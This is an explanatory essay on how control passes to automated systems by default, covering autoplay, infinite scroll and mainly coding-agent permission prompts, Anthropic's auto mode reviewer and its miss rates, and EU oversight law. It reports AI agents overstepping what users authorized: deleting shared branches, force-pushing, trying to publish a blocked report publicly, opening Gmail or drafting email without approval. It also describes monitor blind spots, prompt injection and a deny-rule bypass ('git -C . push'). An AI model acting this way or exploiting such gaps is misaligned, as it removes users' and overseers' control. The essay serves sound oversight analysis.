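# Default handoffs of control to automated systems, and how to design defaults that people can take back

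## How control passes to an automated system without anyone deciding it

A default is what a system does when its user makes no choice. Most defaults set minor details, such as a word processor's font or a new phone's ringtone, but some determine whether a person or the system carries on with an activity. A video service plays another episode unless the viewer objects. A program that writes code runs a command without asking because its user told it weeks ago to stop asking about commands of that sort. In a default handoff like these, control of an activity passes from a person to an automated system because the person did not act, or acted once and was never asked again. Engineers have argued about handoffs to machines since at least the 1970s, first over undersea robots and aircraft. The same arguments now apply to streaming services, social media and AI agents, which are language models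 that carry out tasks by taking actions through software tools.

A default handoff usually removes or weakens a stopping point, a moment when an activity ends unless the person chooses to go on. The end of an episode and the bottom of a page are stopping points.

### Three handoffs, click by click

When autoplay is on, Netflix shows a button for the next episode in the bottom right corner as the credits approach. The next episode starts if the viewer presses the button or does nothing for five seconds. With autoplay off, the same button appears, but the next episode starts only when the viewer presses it, as *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) describes. Autoplay therefore replaces the stop at the end of each episode with a five-second countdown.

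On older web pages, the posts ran out after a while and the reader had to click a link to see more. An endless social media feed loads more posts before the reader reaches the last one. This removes the stopping point at the bottom of the page and puts nothing in its place, not even a countdown. Aza Raskin, the designer who came up with infinite scroll in 2006, explained the reasoning in Masters of Scale's *I regret it*: a designer who makes people choose something they don't care about has failed, and someone still scrolling through search results hasn't found what they want, so they shouldn't have to click "next". Raskin took the idea to Twitter and Google as a more efficient interface, and now admits to having been blind to what companies with an incentive to capture attention would do with it.

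In a video feed, the system decides what comes next and whether the clips ever end. One could object that users keep control because they swipe to each new clip, and *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* allows that a swipe on TikTok could count as a form of active consent. But a swipe only exchanges the current clip for another that the system has chosen.

The third case is a coding agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming work, has a Manual mode in which it stops before most commands and shows an approval prompt, a request that the user allow or refuse one action. In its documentation Anthropic gives the example of an agent that wants to run a project's tests with the command `npm test`. The user sees four options:

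1. Yes.
2. Yes, and don't ask again for `npm test *`.
3. Yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place.
4. No.

If the user picks the second option, the tests run and Claude Code also writes a rule into a settings file in the project. The rule applies to every future session in that project, including its subfolders. The asterisk matches any text, so Claude Code no longer stops to ask before running `npm test` with anything after it. If the agent strings several commands together on one line, the same click can save up to five rules.

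Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow. But the prompt can show only the text of a command, and the same text can have different effects at different times. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project lists under that name, and that script may be different next month. It is also easy to misjudge how long the permission lasts. According to Anthropic, "don't ask again" is permanent for a shell command in that project, but lasts only until the session ends for a file edit.

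### What it takes to get control back

Re-entry means a person resuming control of something an automated system is doing. The person has to notice what the system is doing, understand it, stop it, undo what it did, and change the setting that allowed it. These steps take time and effort, and involve some loss.

Evidence from aviation supports treating the first three separately. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2001) reviewed how pilots fail when they supervise automatic systems. They fail separately at detecting a problem, diagnosing it and intervening. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the display page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. The worst example is the crash at Nagoya, Japan, on 24 April 1994. The copilot of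 an Airbus A300-600 accidentally engaged the go-around mode, and the autopilot began trimming the aircraft to climb, though neither pilot had decided to hand over control of the climb. The pilots, who were trying to continue the landing, almost certainly noticed that something was wrong, but they could not work out what it was or that they had to disengage the autopilot. They also could not overpower it by pushing against the controls, because the design at that time did not allow it. The aircraft pitched up almost to vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

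Everyday software rarely has stakes like these, but it adds the last two parts. Only some of what a program does can be undone, and a setting left unchanged will produce the same handoff again.

| | Next episode | Endless feed | Saved permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Easy, the episode fills the screen | Hard, nothing visibly starts | Hard, no prompt appears |
| Understand | Trivial | Trivial | Sometimes slow, one command among many |
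| Stop | One button | Put the phone down | One key, if the command is still running |
| Undo | Go back an episode; the time is gone | The time is gone | Anything from no work to impossible |
| Change the setting | On Netflix, a page in a web browser | Often no such setting | One dialog |

When the next episode plays automatically, the main obstacle to stopping it is changing the setting. Netflix added a switch in 2020, but put it in the account settings on the browser version of the service. Of the 76 people in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, 92% typically watched on a smart TV. Android Authority's *How to stop Netflix's annoying autoplay* (2022) describes the procedure, which is to open Manage Profiles and untick a box. That is quick for someone who is at a computer and thinking about it, but viewers get irritated while watching on the sofa, and the irritation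 has probably passed by the next morning.

With the feed, the main obstacle is that readers don't notice they have a decision to make, because no event brings it to mind. They can stop at any moment without losing anything, and there is nothing difficult to understand.

A saved permission is easy to remove, but the effects of a command it allowed can be hard to undo. Typing `/permissions` opens a list of every rule and the file it came from, and removing a rule takes effect from the agent's next action, even in the middle of a task. By the time anyone looks, however, the command has usually finished. A test run may leave nothing to undo, while a command that deleted files or published code may be impossible to reverse, even though the user allowed both with much the same click.

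A default is reclaimable if taking back control is easy enough that people who want to do it succeed. Ease in one part of the process doesn't make up for difficulty in another. For example, an excellent permissions dialog doesn't help a user who never notices what the agent ran. Counting how many people keep a default can't establish whether it is reclaimable, because they may all be content with it.

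### Consent and veto

The three cases also differ in what the system does with silence, and automation research has an old way of sorting this. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how a person and a computer could share the running of a remote-controlled underwater vehicle. Their report included a table of ten levels of automation, which later writers condensed. At levels 1 to 4 the computer offers anything from no help to a single suggestion, and the human decides. The upper levels, in the condensed version that Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reproduce, run as follows:

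- Level 5: the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
- Level 6: the human has a restricted time to veto before the computer acts.
- Level 7: the computer acts, then necessarily informs the human.
- Level 8: it informs the human only if asked.
- Level 9: it informs the human only if it decides to.
- Level 10: it decides everything and ignores the human.

The important change comes between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, the machine does nothing if the human is silent, but from level 6 it goes ahead. Aviation researchers call waiting for approval "management by consent" and acting unless stopped "management by exception". In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference moved toward exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical.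 Those conditions are common in ordinary work with a coding agent, so a preference for consent in principle is weak evidence of whether people will tolerate a fortieth approval prompt.

An approval prompt is at level 5, and a countdown is at level 6 because it gives the user a window in which to veto. Netflix's countdown lasts five seconds. A veto may achieve less than it appears to. HBO Max's *How does autoplay work?* describes a ten-second countdown that the viewer can dismiss to watch the credits, but dismissing it only delays the next episode until the current one has completely finished.

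A standing permission has no veto window, because the user has no time to object between the agent's choice of a command and its execution. The original title of the 1978 table limits the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", so each run of a command has its own level. The first run of `npm test` was at level 5, because the user approved it. Every later run is at level 7, because the command executes and then shows up in the session's transcript. By approving one step, the user set the level for an open-ended series of steps. The user can withdraw the rule, but that affects only future commands.

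Johnson and colleagues object that researchers have extended the levels from single steps to whole activities, and the saved permission illustrates the problem. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the label "level 5" fits the first click but not the later actions that the click permits. Johnson and colleagues also point out that level 6 in the original has the computer inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it", yet the table's list of functions contains no stop function, without which the warning is of little use. They also doubt that the levels form an ordered scale, since whoever filters the options may have more power than whoever picks from them. In an endless feed, for example, the reader picks constantly, which looks like a low level of automation, but the system has already filtered the options.

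### The same setting, chosen or inherited

Control can pass to an automated system because a person wanted it to, or because the person never considered the question or didn't know there was one. The resulting setting can be the same either way. YouTube turns autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17, according to its help page *Autoplay videos*, and on by default for adults, according to a 2024 copy of the page. If a sixteen-year-old has autoplay on, they or someone else using the device probably turned it on. An adult with autoplay on may have turned it off and later back on, or may never have seen the switch.

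Anthropic publicly documented this change in Claude Code. In March, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described asking for approval of every file write and shell command as "a safe default", though one that kept people from starting a large task and walking away. In August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. A user who never touched the setting was therefore approving each action in the spring and had a second model approving commands by the autumn. Another user could have reached the same mode by picking the third option in the prompt. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions generally, with version 2.1.283 or later.

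Anthropic's software shows a notice the first time a session starts this way, and the status bar displays the active mode. In the terminal, pressing Shift+Tab once returns the session to Manual, but making Manual the default for future sessions takes a line in a settings file. People who had already set a different default keep it, and the software asks them once whether they want to switch. This approach treats a setting someone chose differently from a default nobody changed, which is possible only if the software records which settings people chose.

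Many handoffs are only partly chosen. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips all permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Those users did choose something, but the click alone doesn't show whether someone who wanted to get a test running also meant to grant the same permission for every session next year. Nor does a person's failure to act prove that they would have refused to hand over control.

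There are four competing views on how to respond to these handoffs. The first is that a system should ask a person before each action. The second is that another model should approve actions by default, because people who face many prompts stop reading them. The third is that the problem comes from designs that remove stopping points, which should be put back. The fourth is that systems will often act without asking, so the effort should go into limits, undo and permissions that expire. The views differ on whether people keep a default because they want it, whether people catch a harmful action when a system asks them about it, and whether a person who wasn't asked can step back in in time.

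## The case for asking a person before each action

If an agent asks before it acts, it does nothing until the person answers, so someone who is at lunch, distracted or undecided gives up no control. Defenders of approval prompts can find them unpleasant and still argue that every alternative replaces the person's answer with a guess, made in advance by a rule or on the spot by another model. A wrong guess about a deletion or a production server, they argue, can do serious damage.

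### What happens at an approval prompt

A language model can't run a command by itself. It writes a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs, and an ordinary program around the model decides whether to carry it out. In Claude Code's Manual mode the sequence goes like this:

1. The model writes a tool call, for example a shell command that deletes a folder.
2. The program checks the call against the user's rules. A rule that forbids the command beats a rule that requires a prompt, and both beat a rule that allows it.
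3. If the rules don't settle the matter, the program halts and shows the person the command with a short description.
4. The person allows the command once, allows it from then on, or refuses.
5. The program either runs the command or blocks it.

OpenAI explains that users of Codex, its coding agent, can similarly approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session.

The program enforces the pause before each action, so the pause works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. Anthropic notes that instructions typed into the conversation influence what the model tries to do, but only the program determines what it is allowed to do. Even an agent that has completely misunderstood its task can't run a command until a person approves it.

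The serious version of this view applies only to actions that change something or reach outside the project, not literally to each action. Claude Code runs most commands that only read things, such as listing a folder, without asking. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default also edits files and runs other commands inside the project folder without asking, within limits that the operating system enforces. It stops to ask only when a command needs the network or the agent needs to edit files elsewhere.

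When Claude Code asks permission to run a command, a plain "No" ends the agent's turn. If the user adds a comment to the "No", the program passes it to the model as the reason for the refusal, and the agent carries on. The user can also add a comment to a "Yes", but the model receives it only after the command has run, so "Yes, but only the test folder" doesn't limit that command.

### Approving a plan

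People can also approve a whole plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, and it normally can't edit the source code until the user accepts. Anthropic lists three ways to respond: accept and continue in auto mode, accept and review each edit, or keep planning. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor before accepting it.

A plan describes what the agent is trying to achieve, so someone who doesn't know shell syntax can still judge whether they want, for example, the login code moved into its own module. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of individual requests, though part of the gap could be because plans are wrong more often. But the agent chooses the exact commands as it works, so it can run a disastrous command while carrying out a sound plan.

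Accepting a plan can itself be a handoff. The first option in the list both approves the plan and assigns a second model to review the actions that follow, so one keypress makes two separate decisions. A person can also accept the plan by mistake, because Shift+Tab usually just changes the mode but accepts the plan while the plan prompt is open. Someone who wants to approve each action has to pick "manually approve edits" and treat the plan as an extra check.

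### Why the person should decide

The most important argument for asking is that the agent can't be sure what the user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete the ones that matched a pattern, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. Neither command looks strange by itself. Whether it was right depends on what the user meant, which the user already knows and the agent has to guess.

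Anthropic's test of its automated reviewer supports asking a person before each action. The reviewer let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

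The 17% represents only about nine actions, and the sample favors human reviewers because Anthropic drew some of the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action. The type of error matters more here than the rate, because a reviewer that mistakes vague remarks for consent gets wrong the one question the user could answer with certainty.

Anthropic called the automated reviewer "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully, and said it shouldn't simply replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In August, when it announced that auto mode would become the default, Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice carries some weight because the company was promoting the opposite habit for everything else. But it applies to careful reviewers, and users approve 97%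 of prompts, so it is unclear how many of them are careful.

A model can often predict which personal data someone would agree to share, so the claim that only the person knows is too strong, at least for data sharing. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data they would let an agent share in a range of imagined situations, then built a model that predicted their decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Without any record of a person's earlier decisions, accuracy was 66.9%. But an error rate of about 15% is high for decisions that can expose someone's medical or financial details. Wu and colleagues call permissions "indispensable" for giving users control, but they also say that constant interruptions defeat the purpose of an agent.

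Consent is also specific to an act. Permission to force-push to one branch does not extend to another, and even Anthropic's auto mode works on this principle. If it blocks a force-push and the user replies "you can force-push", the block stays until the user also names the branch. The approval then covers only that one action unless the user says it should apply to later ones.

Saved permissions and systems that learn from past clicks treat earlier approval as permission for later actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. A third (33.6%) of those 107 said they had become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee often approved requests with little thought because of a deadline. Salerno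 and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or hurry, so a system shouldn't treat it as a wish to stop being asked. This is a good argument against inferring permission from clicks, but it also weakens the case for prompts, because a hurried click is weak consent even to the action it approves.

Prompts also leave a record of who allowed what. OpenAI's Codex can export a log of every approval and denial that notes whether the decision came from the user or from a setting, although the export is off by default. If a database is deleted, investigators can start with the person who approved the command, whereas an automatic approval leads them to a configuration file that someone may have written months earlier. The log can't show whether the approver read the command. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, only 47.7% of respondents believed they read requests carefully,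 and 20.6% approved by default. An employer could blame an employee for approving a command that the employee had no realistic chance of assessing.

Finally, when the user refuses a command before it runs, there is nothing to undo. Once it has run, the user has to find out what it did and repair any damage, if that is possible. Asking first only interrupts the user, but the interruptions add up, and one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

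A refusal can also achieve less than the user intended. One interviewee, debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask permission, refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still complying with those refusals. Saved prohibitions have a similar problem. In Claude Code, a rule against commands that begin with `git push` doesn't match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let people rule out a whole approach, such as anything that requires a password, as well as a single step. Attaching a comment to a refusal partly does this, but the model has to interpret the comment, and the program doesn't enforce it.

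### How practitioners decide

The people in Salerno and colleagues' study don't weigh every request from scratch. They rely on four considerations:

| Consideration | What survey respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Scope | 98.1% are more willing to grant read-only access, and 81.3% access with clear bounds |
| Risk | 76.6% look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges |
| Fit with the task | 67.3% are less willing when a request doesn't match what they asked for |
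| Environment | 82.2% are more willing when the agent works in an isolated environment |

Of the respondents, 61.7% would never give an agent sensitive data, 58.9% would never give it email or other personal information, and 56.1% would never grant it administrator rights. Only 23.4% would never allow a deletion, which makes sense because the harm depends on what the agent deletes and whether a backup exists. One interviewee's agent, working in a confined environment, asked to delete the C drive. When an agent asks to delete something, this interviewee usually asks for the reason and, if it is good, deletes the item by hand.

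These answers suggest where prompts are worth the interruption. A user can write most of the limits on scope and environment into settings before work begins, and an absolute prohibition needs no prompt at all. Whether an action fits the task is harder to specify in advance, because it depends on what the user wants that day and on a command the agent hasn't written yet. Two interviewees had seen agents stay within their permissions and still do too much. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and the agent also changed others, which the same permission allowed.

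The answers are self-reports from volunteers, recruited largely through professional contacts and social media, and people may well be less discerning when using an agent than when filling in a questionnaire. Reported understanding also varied with the method. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents do, while almost half of the interviewees, who answered in their own words, described partial understanding or none. People who can't tell what a command will do will have trouble judging whether it matches what they meant.

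### What users lose when products stop asking

A defender of prompts can also point to weaknesses in the alternatives. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that the commercial products tended toward two extremes, frequent prompts or automatic decisions that users could barely see or influence.

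Claude's chatbot, for instance, offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Even on "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking, and the browser console showed that the software had tagged the request as needing no approval. When asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the researchers' prompt. Users could prevent this only by disabling the tool entirely. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder. New sessions started without access, but old sessions stayed in the history and kept it. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail without permission, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode needed permission to do so.

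Codex did better, with an explicit switch for automatic review that was off by default, but users couldn't turn it on for only some tools. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. None combined low effort for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't rely on an AI model's judgment.

Companies update these products constantly and may have fixed some of the faults since June. Michael and Roesner don't recommend more prompting, because people who face too many prompts ignore warnings and grant too much. Their tests support a narrower demand, that a setting labeled "Needs approval" should always produce a request for approval.

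### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems without requiring approval prompts. Under European Commission's *Article 14*, in the text consolidated as at 27 July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

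- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Most of Article 14 describes a supervisor who can step in, which is closer to management by exception than to management by consent. It requires confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match. The law allows exceptions to this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

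The AI Act's duty to keep people aware of automation bias may not achieve much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 journal article, argues that the Act focuses on providers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that authorities will find the awareness duty hard to enforce. For example, a developer who knows about over-reliance can still approve the sixtieth request of the afternoon without reading it, because there are so many requests and a deadline to meet.

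These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment postponed them. For stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Commission's text shows no change to Article 14. The Act classes stand-alone systems as high-risk by their use, so once the duties apply, Article 14 would cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that writes ordinary software.

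## The case for letting a second model approve actions by default

Users approve nearly every permission prompt, and many get tired of the prompts and switch them off. People who favor an automated reviewer argue that, for these users, the realistic alternative to a second model is no review at all. They mostly accept that a careful person would do the job better.

### What people do with prompts

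The usage figures come from companies with products to sell, but the approval rates agree closely. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports an approval rate of 97.1% for a week of sessions with Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In that week, 13.4% of sessions started with a setting that lets every tool run without approval.

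Other users leave prompts on but write rules that suppress most of them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. In Anthropic's figures, 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything that starts an interpreter such as Python. The second permission is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python script can do almost anything a shell command can. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI also allowed every command beginning with "python". They argue that this makes frequent prompts a security problem in their own right.

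CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely.

A 97% approval rate is weak evidence that people review carelessly, since most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve most of them too. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it reviews. The argument holds only if people miss the dangerous commands. To show this, Anthropic relies on an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than its automated reviewer did.

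### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's version, auto mode, sorts an agent's actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So does anything the user's own rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the user can review them later in version control, the system that records changes to the code.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

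Auto mode suspends any saved rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a blanket permission for Python. Otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would skip the reviewer. The rule stays in the settings file and applies again once the user leaves auto mode. Some actions never get automatic approval, such as deleting critical folders or using a tool that the user has marked "ask".

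A separate probe scans each tool's output before the agent sees it, because a web page or file can contain text planted to hijack the agent, an attack called prompt injection. If the text looks like an attack, the agent still receives it, but the probe adds a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to what the user asked for.

The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word answer and is told to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower and more expensive second stage rarely runs.

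In both stages, as Anthropic described the design in March, the reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the reviewer to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. It also removes tool results because any planted instructions would arrive in them. The drawback is that the reviewer can't check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

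Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs for the reviewer. When the reviewer also received the agent's explanations and the tool results, it did worse on overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user authorized. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. By August, Anthropic had added a few facts about the agent's environment to the reviewer's input, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

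The reviewer's instructions contain more than twenty block rules, which fall into four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside
- weakening security, for example by disabling logs
- crossing trust boundaries, for example by searching for passwords the agent could use
- skipping safeguards on shared systems or changing other people's work

Narrow exceptions to the block rules cover routine cases, such as installing a package that the project already lists. The reviewer checks the block rules first, then the exceptions, then whether the user authorized the action. A question like "can we fix this?" doesn't count as authorization. The reviewer is instructed to judge a command by what it does, not how it looks, so if the agent writes and runs a script, the reviewer evaluates the script.

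A clear request from the user can override most block rules, but not a hard denial, such as the one against sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who still wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organizations can add their own hard denials.

Agents can also delegate work to other agents, which creates a loophole. The second agent receives its instructions from the first, so every task looks as if a user ordered it. Auto mode therefore reviews the task when the first agent hands it over, and reviews the second agent's actions again before it returns its results.

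When auto mode blocks an action, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason along with an instruction to find a safer way and not to evade the block. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or shuts the agent down if it has no way to ask anyone. Unless the agent asks for help sooner, the person gets the decision back only after repeated blocks.

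### What the error rates measure

In March Anthropic published results for the first stage alone and for the whole process:

| Test | What the rate counts | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

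The 0.4% rate means about 40 mistaken blocks in 10,000 actions. These are an inconvenience, since each usually requires only a second attempt. The other two rates measure danger, but they are shares of dangerous actions rather than of all actions, so a 17% miss rate doesn't mean that 17% of sessions go wrong. Estimating how often a user would be harmed also requires knowing how often agents attempt something dangerous, which the table doesn't include.

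The second stage removes about 95% of the mistaken blocks but also lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted more risk in exchange for fewer interruptions. That could still be safer overall if blocking one harmless action in twelve would drive users back to skipping all checks.

The 17% is also imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases. Even if those cases were a fair sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 30%. The 5.7% comes from a much larger test, but the attempted leaks were artificial, and leaking data is easier to recognize as wrong than deleting one branch too many.

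### From an option to the default

Users at first had to turn auto mode on. Anthropic released it in March 2026 as a research preview on its Team plan and presented it as a safer alternative to skipping permission checks. On 7 August, a week before auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans, the company stopped charging those customers for the part of their usage that came from the reviewer model.

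Large organizations on the Enterprise plan and customers who use Claude through the API or a cloud provider kept the old default at first so that administrators could study the change. That exemption ended for terminal and VS Code sessions with version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organizations switched.

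The August change moved only people who had never set a default and whose Team administrator hadn't set one either. Users can pin Manual mode by setting `defaultMode` to `manual` under `permissions` in a personal settings file. Administrators can set a default for everyone or disable auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, if a project's settings file specifies auto mode, Claude Code ignores that setting and uses the built-in default instead of the user's. Because the built-in default is now auto mode, such a project could apparently override a user's choice of Manual. Starting the session with `--permission-mode manual` avoids this because the flag takes priority over the settings files.

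Vonk (2026) had already chosen auto mode in June, but *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* treats the August change as a separate matter because a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it". The people Anthropic moved were mostly still getting prompts, so the argument that the alternative is no review doesn't apply to most of them. It does describe people who start sessions with all prompts switched off, but they have made a choice, and the new default leaves it alone. For those who were still getting prompts, the second model replaced a human reviewer, perhaps a tired one, so the case for moving them depends on how badly people review.

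### What other coding agents do

Four rival products use the same idea, but only one of them makes it a default:

| Product | Who gets it | If the reviewer doesn't approve |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Default | The agent tries another way, and the user decides after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total |
| Cursor, Auto-review | Default for new users, opt-in for existing ones | The agent tries another way, and some blocks lead to a prompt |
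| Codex, Auto-review | Opt-in | The agent finds a safer way or asks, and stops after repeated denials |
| GitHub Copilot, assisted permissions | Opt-in, though administrators can make it the default | The user decides |
| Kiro, Approve for me | Opt-in | The user decides unclear cases, and the reviewer blocks unsafe ones |

Cursor's reviewer can open project files before it decides, because the command `python script.py` doesn't show what the script does. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

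In Codex, most actions run inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can touch, and the reviewer model sees only requests to go beyond it. OpenAI calls replacing the user with this model "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox's limits stay the same. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. In manual mode, the user would have had to review all 720 requests. In a test on synthetic examples of overreach, the reviewer caught 90.3% of them.

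Copilot's assisted permissions, which GitHub (2026) made generally available on 26 October, let clearly safe actions proceed and leave all others to the user. Kiro's Approve for me, released on 10 November, has three outcomes. In a week of internal use, permission rules settled about 70% of actions and the reviewing model handled the rest. It passed about 2% of its cases to the user, or roughly six in every thousand of all actions. Kiro charges each review to the user's plan, which Anthropic does not do on its individual and Team plans.

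Copilot and Kiro prompt the user about doubtful actions, which leaves the user more control than in Claude Code, where the agent usually tries something else. But prompting only works if the reviewer recognizes an action as doubtful. When the reviewer makes a confident mistake, none of the five products prompts the user.

### Who gains and who supplies the evidence

All these companies benefit when their agents run longer without stopping. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic also reports that users of auto mode on business plans complete about 25% more sets of code changes, but the most active programmers may have adopted it first. The same companies supply most of the safety evidence, so each piece needs checking, although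 defenders can point out that Anthropic published its unflattering 17% figure and paid outside firms to attack the system.

The comparison closest to real use is weaker evidence than its figures suggest. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then graded them for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

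These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they can differ even when both modes do the same amount of harm. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, six of which did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't say how often the systems flagged each kind of session.

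The two groups may also have done different work, because some customers follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand. One engineer in Vorwerck's account, Chad Kunsman at the software company Gusto, turns off auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each action himself. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more serious accidents because more is at stake. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it can't show that it is.

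The outside tests give mixed support. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed.

A second firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks on three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The results are more informative for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Some of that drop could come from the sandbox.

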